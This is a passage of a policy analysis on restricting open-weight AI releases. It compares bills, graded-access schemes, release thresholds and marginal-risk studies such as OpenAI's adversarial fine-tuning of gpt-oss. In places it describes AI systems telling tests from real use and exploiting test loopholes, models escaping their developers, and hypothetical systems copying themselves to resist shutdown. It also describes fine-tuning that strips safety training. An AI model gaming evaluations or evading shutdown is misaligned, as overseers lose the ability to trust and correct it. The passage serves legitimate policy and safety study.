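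The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, comes closest to addressing collective control. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that could plan and carry out actions to take away human control. Companies would need authorization from a new federal department to develop or distribute other qualifying advanced models, and some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

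The bill treats open and closed models alike, so a developer could not escape the prohibition on superintelligence by making a model's safety training hard to remove. The bill is mainly aimed at systems that take control by their own actions, whereas gradual disempowerment could come from obedient systems that never try to take control.

Some other proposals could affect open release indirectly. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If this requirement covered copies on other people's computers, which a developer cannot shut down, those companies could not release their models openly. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

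Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Most proposals try to prevent the removal of safeguards by restricting release, while this one would ban the tools. Prosecutors might be able to act against programs sold for removing refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning software can also remove them, so a law would have to distinguish the two by purpose. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who disable technical safeguards. It would not cover the outside users who usually modify open models.

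All of these were still proposals when Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

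President Trump remains in office, so any law will probably need support from both parties. Companies that depend on open models are also lobbying. The Business Software Alliance has asked lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2 December 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The new majorities make some regulation of advanced models more likely, but that does not mean they support a ban on open release.

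### Graded access instead of publication

Many researchers prefer options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, which would not restrict most current open models. Models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value would go only to researchers with checked credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give users the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and tests, and the tiers could loosen as methods for tracing and protecting models improve. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

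The restricted stage of a staged release can be short. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. NIST's testing centre rated it the most capable open model it had evaluated for cyber tasks, about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic recorded 50 successes in 410 attempts to exploit software flaws from start to finish, against 56 for its own closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports these results, along with Z.AI's remark that the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than expected late in training.

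Two weeks may give defenders some time to prepare, but it is little time to find out whether a model's dispositions survive fine-tuning.

Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation would make independent certifying bodies, instead of developers, responsible for graded access. They divide AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have modest abilities and could have open weights. Systems for research and business would face more checks as their abilities grew, from licences that restrict use to registration and monitoring. The public could not download the most capable systems, but vetted organisations could use them through a hosted service or similar arrangement that records each use and lets the provider withdraw access.

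A system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and a combined measure of its purpose and safety each indicate a tier, and the highest of these applies. Under the autonomy test, a system that works for long periods with authority over outside actions moves towards the top tier, even if its other abilities would put it lower. This describes the ministry's model rather well, since the danger comes from how much officials have delegated to it, which tests for help with weapons would probably miss.

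These proposals share a weakness in their vetting, because a government department or a large company is the kind of applicant that would pass. Hosted access therefore protects collective control much better than a restricted download, because the organisation never holds the weights. Even with hosted access, the provider has to be willing to refuse an important customer.

### The closest match to a conditional ban

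The table compares the main proposals. The last column matters most because a ban justified by the fact that safety training can be removed should end once developers can make that training last.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What it would bar | Would durable safeguards lift the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as of July 2024 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer, subject to lawsuits by the attorney general | Release without reasonable assurance against critical harm, including from fine-tuned versions | Probably |
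| House Republican report | Chinese origin | Federal government | Use in federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | No |
| MacCarthy | A failed safety assessment | Federal government | Access through hosting sites and cloud companies | Only if assessors test for durability |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Whatever development, deployment or internal use the order covers | Only if they remove the imminent risk |
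| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Listed dangerous capabilities | A new federal department | Superintelligence entirely; other advanced models without authorization | Not for superintelligence |
| Manhattan Institute | A laboratory's claim to antitrust relief | Independent evaluators | Scheduled release of a model that has not passed | Only if evaluators test for durability |
| China's draft | Computing power, size or a top-ten ranking | Chinese authorities | Export of weights without a licence | No |
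| Özcan and colleagues | Exceeding safety thresholds | Developers, using standards from safety institutes | Unrestricted downloads | Possibly |
| Toh and Jain | The highest tier on any of four measures | Independent certifying body | Public download of top-tier weights | In the middle tier, but apparently not at the top |

Toh and Jain come closest to proposing such a ban. They say the test that matters for any open-weight release is whether the system's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If someone has shown that the safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves provisionally into the next tier up until its developer supplies better evidence that they are durable. Moving up from the middle tier would take a system's weights off the public internet.

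The proposal still differs from a conditional ban because its top tier rules out public downloads, so the most capable systems seem to stay closed however durable their safeguards are. Toh and Jain's mathematical summary is less definite on this point. It limits how widely people may access a system, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloading by anyone), and this limit may rise as demonstrated safety improves. It is unclear from the summary alone whether enough safety could ever raise a frontier model's limit to 1.

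Read literally, the rule on removable safeguards would exclude even small teaching models from the open tier, because fine-tuning can undo any current safeguard. Toh and Jain clearly do not want this, so a law would have to apply the rule only above some level of capability.

They also have safeguards in general in mind, mostly against weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. To turn their scheme into the ban at issue, a legislature would have to add a model's disposition to protect collective control to the safeguards that assessors try to remove. It would also have to decide whether a frontier model that passed the assessment could ever be published. SB 1047 is the closest legislation to such a ban. It does not name open weights, but it makes developers answerable for what other people do to their models.

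## Where should the threshold be set?

A ban on releasing models above a capability threshold needs a way to tell which models exceed it before their weights are published. Existing laws and proposals rely on four measurements: the computing power used to train a model, its test results as released, its test results after a skilled team has tried to make it dangerous, and how far it trails the best closed models. These measurements can give conflicting results for the same model. The people who devised them were mainly concerned with weapons and cyberattacks.

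### Computing power used in training

The simplest threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and may pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers of open models can skip some paperwork only if the model is below the threshold. A developer that fulfils all these duties can still publish the weights of a model above it.

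Some proposed treaties would forbid training AI models with more than a certain amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference that suggests the choice of number is largely guesswork.

A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is useful mainly because a developer can estimate that number before training begins, when there are no weights to publish or steal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes mechanisms for a worldwide pause, adds that tests of dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of.

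Outsiders can only roughly check how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal the largest data centres, which use too much power and space to hide, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That paper examines whether a developer could avoid notice by spreading the work over many smaller sites. But a satellite image does not show what the computers inside a data centre are training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that regulators have no independent technical means of confirming the amount of computing power a developer declares.

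A more serious problem is that the same amount of computing power buys more capability every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year, and at the fastest, less than 2 × 10²³. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. It would also cover more models that are no longer close to the frontier. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

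Training is also only part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Anyone who downloads a model can decide how long to let it run. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the American one that President Trump revoked counts this later computing power.

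Distillation from a stronger model can make a small model much more capable than the computing power used in its own training would suggest. The EU partly accounts for this. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total for a distilled model includes the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that developers must count the computing power used to generate artificial training data. But a developer that distils a rival's closed model through its public service may not know how much computing power the original took.

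Counting operations also works badly for fine-tuning that removes safety training, because this can take very little computing power. The Commission says that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's computing power. For a model right at the threshold, that means over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but fine-tuning on just ten examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests.

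Toh and Jain conclude that computing power should set a model's minimum tier. In their scheme, a large training run can put a model in a stricter tier, but a small one does not exempt it. This seems the right use for a measurement that is available early and easy to make, but crude.

### What the model does in tests

Tests measure ability more directly. Zhang describes three main ways to test whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks: automated tests, experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Most leading developers have published safety policies that set triggers in these fields. They promise to add safeguards, restrict access or keep a model to themselves if its results pass a trigger.

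Each company chooses its own tests and triggers. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, and added protections. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which had higher combined scores than Opus 4 on general tests. General tests do not measure help with weapons, and Anthropic had not disclosed its own tests, so outsiders could not tell whether the two companies had judged the same danger differently. A law would at least require every company to use the same test.

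Even with a common test, dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Danger is also harder to rule out in strong models. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that clear answers about the next threshold might soon be impossible. Barnett says any test result is hard to translate into a level of risk.

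The biggest flaw in testing the released version of an open model is that it confuses what the model can do with what it will do. A model that refuses dangerous questions scores low even if it could answer them. This test is fair for a closed model, because customers will meet the same refusals and the company can watch for attempts to get round them. Once the weights are public, the score applies to only one of the many versions that people will run.

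### What an attacker could make it do

The alternative is to measure a model's worst-case capability, the most that a skilled and well-funded group could get out of it. Testers train the model on dangerous material, edit its weights or alter its internal processing, and then give it the same tests. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary before any open release. They also cite research showing that the gap between a model with its safeguards and one without them widens as models grow. Tests of the released version are therefore most misleading for the largest models.

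OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. According to Zhang, the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on this test, including open models from other companies, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

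Fewer people can carry out such tests than can run a question set, because the tests require the model's weights, specialists and a good deal of computing power. Casper and colleagues regard the resources required as a serious obstacle to checking the thousands of modified models uploaded to hosting sites. A ban could avoid most of this work by requiring tests only of original models above a modest compute floor. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a floor could exclude many popular small models from testing.

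A worst-case test is only as good as the attack it uses. Attacks keep improving, so Tse and colleagues are too generous when they say that the test gives a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract. A team that wants its model to pass also has little reason to attack it hard. The law would have to specify how hard the team must try, or assign the test to someone else.

### Distance behind the best closed model

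A regulator could also compare an open model with the best current closed models. Tse and colleagues want the strictest testing, with outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and only light checks for those well below. They reason that a model adds little danger if people can already get a better one.

Anyone can make this comparison for publicly available models. But companies may restrict their best models to internal use or selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Outsiders then cannot tell how far ahead the frontier is. The gap also varies by type of task.

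A threshold based on distance from the best closed model moves whenever that model improves. A model that was too dangerous to release openly in January may be well below the frontier by December, although it can do the same harm. Distance is therefore a poor threshold for pathogen risks. The availability of a closed model through a monitored service is also a weak reason to release an unmonitored equivalent.

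The capability gap between closed and open models may be a better guide to collective control than absolute capability. If closed models have protective dispositions and open ones can lose them, an official who wants an obedient model has to accept any loss of quality that comes with using an open one, so a smaller gap makes switching easier. But a model some way behind the leaders could still be adequate for running a ministry's paperwork, so a regulator would also need to know how capable a model must be to do that work.

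### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to set thresholds for open weights, a voluntary framework. Developers who follow it consider four things together.

The deployment environment is where people use the model and under what supervision. The developer of a closed model controls much of this, while an open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private home. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI company, all of whom get access to an open model at the same time.

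Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially those that would otherwise be the bottleneck. For an open model, developers should judge this by the worst case. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, through measures such as better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Under the framework, a model crosses the threshold when the first three factors exceed what resilience can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another, which makes the threshold hard to apply to weights that anyone in the world can download.

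Open-weight models may need a lower threshold than closed ones because a closed developer can reduce some of the risk with filters, monitoring and account checks. Publishing the weights removes these protections and lets more kinds of people modify the model, so a capability level that would be safe in a company's hosted service may be unsafe in a downloadable model. Tse and colleagues add that the threshold for open models could rise over time if their users helped to find and fix dangers.

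Developers then place the model in one of three zones. A model belongs in the green zone if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody strips its safeguards or trains it to do harm, and the developer may publish it in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users, or offers it through an API while deciding whether to release the weights. A model belongs in the red zone if it crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable in a field such as biology or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework relies only on the wider community to try to limit the damage.

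The green zone is stricter than it sounds. Developers who took it literally would publish in full only models that were acceptable with their safety training removed, which is close to the conditional ban at issue here, without its legal force. But the framework gives no formula for combining the four dimensions, and recommends a "holistic judgment" instead. That may be sensible advice for a careful company, but a court could hardly use it to decide whether a company had broken the law. It is also unclear what allows a model to leave the yellow zone, since releasing it in stages does not make its safeguards harder to remove.

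### One model under different rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to distil a large model into a smaller one. On a test of hazardous abilities, scored from 0 to 100, the small model gets 20 as released and 45 after adversarial training, in which testers train it to be as dangerous as they can. If the regulator has set the limit at 40, the model is below the limit as released but above it after adversarial training.

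Applying all the rules requires three more invented details. The large original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The regulator has considered a stricter limit of 30 for open models. A rule based on distance would block the release of any open model whose worst-case score is less than 20 points behind the best closed model's.

| Rule | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, small model only | 8 × 10²⁴ against 10²⁵ | Published |
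| Computing power, original included | 5.8 × 10²⁵ against 10²⁵ | Stopped |
| Test as released | 20 against 40 | Published |
| Test as released, stricter limit for open models | 20 against 30 | Published |
| Test after adversarial training | 45 against 40 | Stopped |
| Distance, when the best closed model scores 60 | 15 points behind | Stopped |
| Distance, when the best closed model scores 75 | 30 points behind | Published |

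Only the test after adversarial training stops the model because of what it can be made to do. Counting the original model's computing power also stops it, but would stop a large translation model that scored 12 at its worst too. The distance rule gives two different results only because a closed developer has improved its own product.

The stricter limit for open models is still too high. Adversarial training raised this model's score by 25 points, so the limit would have to be 15 to keep the worst case at 40. No regulator could know that without running the adversarial test, and the increase will differ for the next model, so a lower threshold is a poor substitute for testing the worst case.

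A practical law might use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the worst-case score to decide which ones developers may publish. In the example, a computing threshold of 10²⁵ that ignored the original model would have exempted this model from testing. The law would need a lower computing threshold, or a power like the Commission's to designate a model below it if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

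### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

A score for hazardous abilities would not show whether a model threatens collective control. The framework does not address that threat either, because it excludes loss-of-control and systemic risks for lack of substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

This reason is stronger than it may look because it compares open release with closed release. A ministry can delegate its work to a closed model as easily as to an open one, and closed models have also escaped their developers' control, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did. If both kinds of release weakened collective control equally, a threshold for open weights alone would do nothing to protect it.

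But researchers would be unlikely to find a difference between open and closed release yet, whether or not the argument for a ban is right. The argument is that open release will be worse once closed models have dispositions that protect collective control and open models lose them through fine-tuning. While no law requires these dispositions in closed models, there is little protection for open release to remove.

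Open release has a more obvious disadvantage for models that act on their own. Barnett considers future systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He classes the release of such systems as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks that even shutting down the global internet might not stop a dangerous one. These systems are hypothetical, so his argument is not the evidence that Tse and colleagues ask for. But the first case might be irreversible, so it would be odd to wait for one before taking the danger into account.

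The framework is also inconsistent. It adopts red lines for loss of control and large-scale manipulation from an earlier framework, and a model that crosses either line belongs in the red zone. A developer would then have to suspend release because of a danger missing from the framework's own list of risks. The European Commission, by contrast, includes loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, whether or not the weights are open.

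### What to measure for collective control

A release threshold has to depend on something a regulator can measure in a model before anyone publishes it, but gradual disempowerment happens to a society afterwards. Most candidate thresholds either can be measured before release or track the risk of gradual disempowerment, but not both.

The threshold could be based on how much of an institution's work AI can take over. This measure follows from the theory that institutions have served people because they could not run without them. Before release, a regulator could estimate what share of the tasks in a tax office or an army a model does well enough, and cheaply enough, to replace the staff. But that share does not show who is in charge. A minister may keep firm control of a ministry that automates nine tenths of its drafting, yet lose control of one that automates only the decision about which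 files she sees. Nobody has yet found the tipping points beyond which people's influence is critically weakened. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and co-authors list finding them as a research priority, along with telling helpful assistance from harmful displacement.

The length of task that a model can complete unsupervised is easier to measure. It matters because a model that works longer without supervision pauses less often for approval, giving people fewer chances to object. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The research organisation METR uses a looser standard, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*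 (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A limit of one working day would therefore already apply to leading models. A much higher limit would need new tests that include office work, since skill at programming may not predict skill at running a department.

Toh and Jain's autonomy test covers authority as well as time. Its scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. But whoever runs an open model chooses how much authority to give it, so a regulator would have to assume the highest level the model could handle.

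Persuasion is the third obvious candidate, because citizens who cannot form their own opinions have little control over anything. The framework's red lines already cover it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, so a threshold at the level of human experts would come too late for some models. A persuasion threshold is also better suited to a propaganda campaign than to the slower process that Kulveit and co-authors describe, because the ministry's model can shut out the minister without persuading anyone.

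Other researchers try to measure the loss of human influence directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI, and distinguishes it from deference, since relying on good advice need not be harmful. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent machines. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects different values from the work of people alone, important work will drift away from human values. A regulator could test for this before release by giving the same policy problems to officials with and without the model and comparing their drafts. Records of everyday use would be more informative, but only companies that host models have them.

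*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers the broadest measure, a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 that represents people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. The paper presents the scale as conceptual shorthand and states that it does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.8 might describe a healthy democracy or a country in which a few hundred owners decide everything, and that difference matters here. The paper also counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of recovering their influence. This part would be easier to test. A government could switch off its AI systems for a week as a drill and see which offices could still function. The result would show how dependent the government had become on AI, but not which model had caused the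 dependence.

Of these candidates, the length of the administrative tasks a model can complete unsupervised seems the most useful for a release threshold. A laboratory can measure it before release, and it relates directly to whether an institution could do without the people who might object. The testers should first train the model to obey, then include improper orders among the tasks, to measure how much a copy without safety training could do for someone who wanted to bypass elected officials. The choice of limit would still be largely guesswork. Barnett, writing about governments' ability to restrain AI, warns that they may recognize the point of no return only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. That argument supports a lower limit but does not establish how low, and taken to its conclusion it would justify banning almost any release.

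### Who should raise or lower it

Any threshold will need frequent revision, and the EU's experience shows that legal power to revise it is not enough. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as technology changes, and allows it to do so without a full vote of the European Parliament. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to revising it.

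A single computing-power threshold cannot be both lowered to account for cheaper training and raised to exclude the growing number of unremarkable models above it. This is another reason to use computing power only to decide which models need testing.

Toh and Jain consider three options for who decides. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody checks their work. Legislatures and regulators have authority but are slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, independent certifying bodies, with an international organisation to set common criteria. Özcan and colleagues would rely on government AI safety institutes, but note that Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models while Singapore's is more interested in particular applications. Tse and colleagues leave most decisions to developers but ask them to review their thresholds periodically, because many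 small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. A company that wants to publish its next model is badly placed to judge that cumulative risk.

If the threshold is meant to protect collective control, a government has its own conflict of interest, because its ministries are among the likely users of an obedient model. A legislature could fix the principle, for example that no published model's worst-case score may exceed a set limit, and leave the tests and numbers to a body that the executive cannot dismiss. The legislature should also make the limit harder to raise than to lower. The body can later correct a limit that is too low, with only some releases delayed, but nobody can recall models published while the limit is too high.

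## How much risk does open release add to what is already available?

Keeping a dangerous model's weights private does not protect anyone if people can already do the same harm with a search engine, a closed model or last year's open model. Much of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. In January 2025, in the first edition of their survey, Bengio and colleagues reported a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

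### A test in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version of the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from computer security, and it covers one kind of misuse at a time. Some of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
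2. Estimate how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, but criminals were already writing them, and spam filters can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. The model therefore adds less risk than its writing ability suggests.

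Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People were already using open image models to make them of specific people, and had little trouble getting round the safeguards.

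The marginal-risk test is a useful check on alarming demonstrations. MacCarthy describes one by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. Estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing whether the answer was correct, how much of it was already published, and whether a beginner could have acted on it.

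Kapoor and colleagues said that their test covers only intentional misuse, and they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. They also said that the test cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits.

Some of their findings are also out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open model to find security flaws automatically. By August 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 was exploiting software flaws almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. These were tests rather than real attacks, but anyone concluding that the risk is low would now need new evidence.

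### The NTIA's decision to wait

The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, applied the same idea in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, and it drew on 332 public comments.

NTIA's *Background* chapter defines a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. First, open models must pose more of the risk than comparable closed models. Second, they must pose more of it than smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines. Third, future releases must add to the risk from weights already published.

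NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out in the future. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, it therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option. It recommended that the government meanwhile collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators and thresholds, and act if the risks grew.

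The NTIA admitted that, under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. That may be too late, because nobody can reverse an open release.

The NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is weak support for leaving today's models unrestricted. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by months, and President Trump has revoked the order that produced the NTIA's report. The government still does some of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted, such as NIST's assessment of GLM-5.3, but nobody has settled what result would trigger a restriction. In June 2026 Zhang observed that American and British government bodies recognise restricting releases as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for doing so.

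### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

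The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and solve specialist problems, including finding errors that another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges.

They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. Zhang's summary instead puts gpt-oss slightly below o3 on practical laboratory knowledge. Compared with the best of the other open models, the altered model was roughly level on two tests, slightly ahead on another, and clearly ahead on troubleshooting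 laboratory work. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

The hacking results were less worrying. Extra training barely helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology with open models, without advancing the frontier much. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the weights after its safety advisers agreed that even the altered model fell short of "High" capability. In biology, that label means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

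This was a much better test than counting refusals, but its design affected the result. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The comparison with o3 in biology is more debatable. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without its refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. This assumes that a closed model's safeguards do almost nothing to stop attackers. If they stop some, open release adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

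### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests cannot show whether a beginner could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

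The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

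When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution against treating the result as a worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and users are becoming more skilled.

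The trial tested only closed models, run without their safety filters, so it did not compare them with open ones. If AI as a whole adds little risk beyond what is already on the internet, open release cannot add much. But even if the trial had found a large effect, it would not have shown how much depended on publishing weights.

### Newer trials

Beginners seem to gain more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials involving human participants. In one trial of 57 beginners, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. Another trial reported improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, which were also 2025 models.

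The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same distinction between digital and physical work. It also reports that AI agents now outperform the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory work. If machines do more of the physical lab work, the clumsiness that held back Hong's participants will matter less.

The most recent result is from a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) by Reflection, an American start-up that makes open models. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with one significant outlier, and the company acknowledges both limitations.

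No published laboratory trial appears to have used models from 2026, though Reflection says it has begun some such trials. The biological risk added by releasing the models people are downloading now is largely unknown.

### Small additions add up

Reflection compared Beam with a model that another company had published four months earlier. The test usually works this way, which leads to the main objection to it. If developers compare each release only with the last, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

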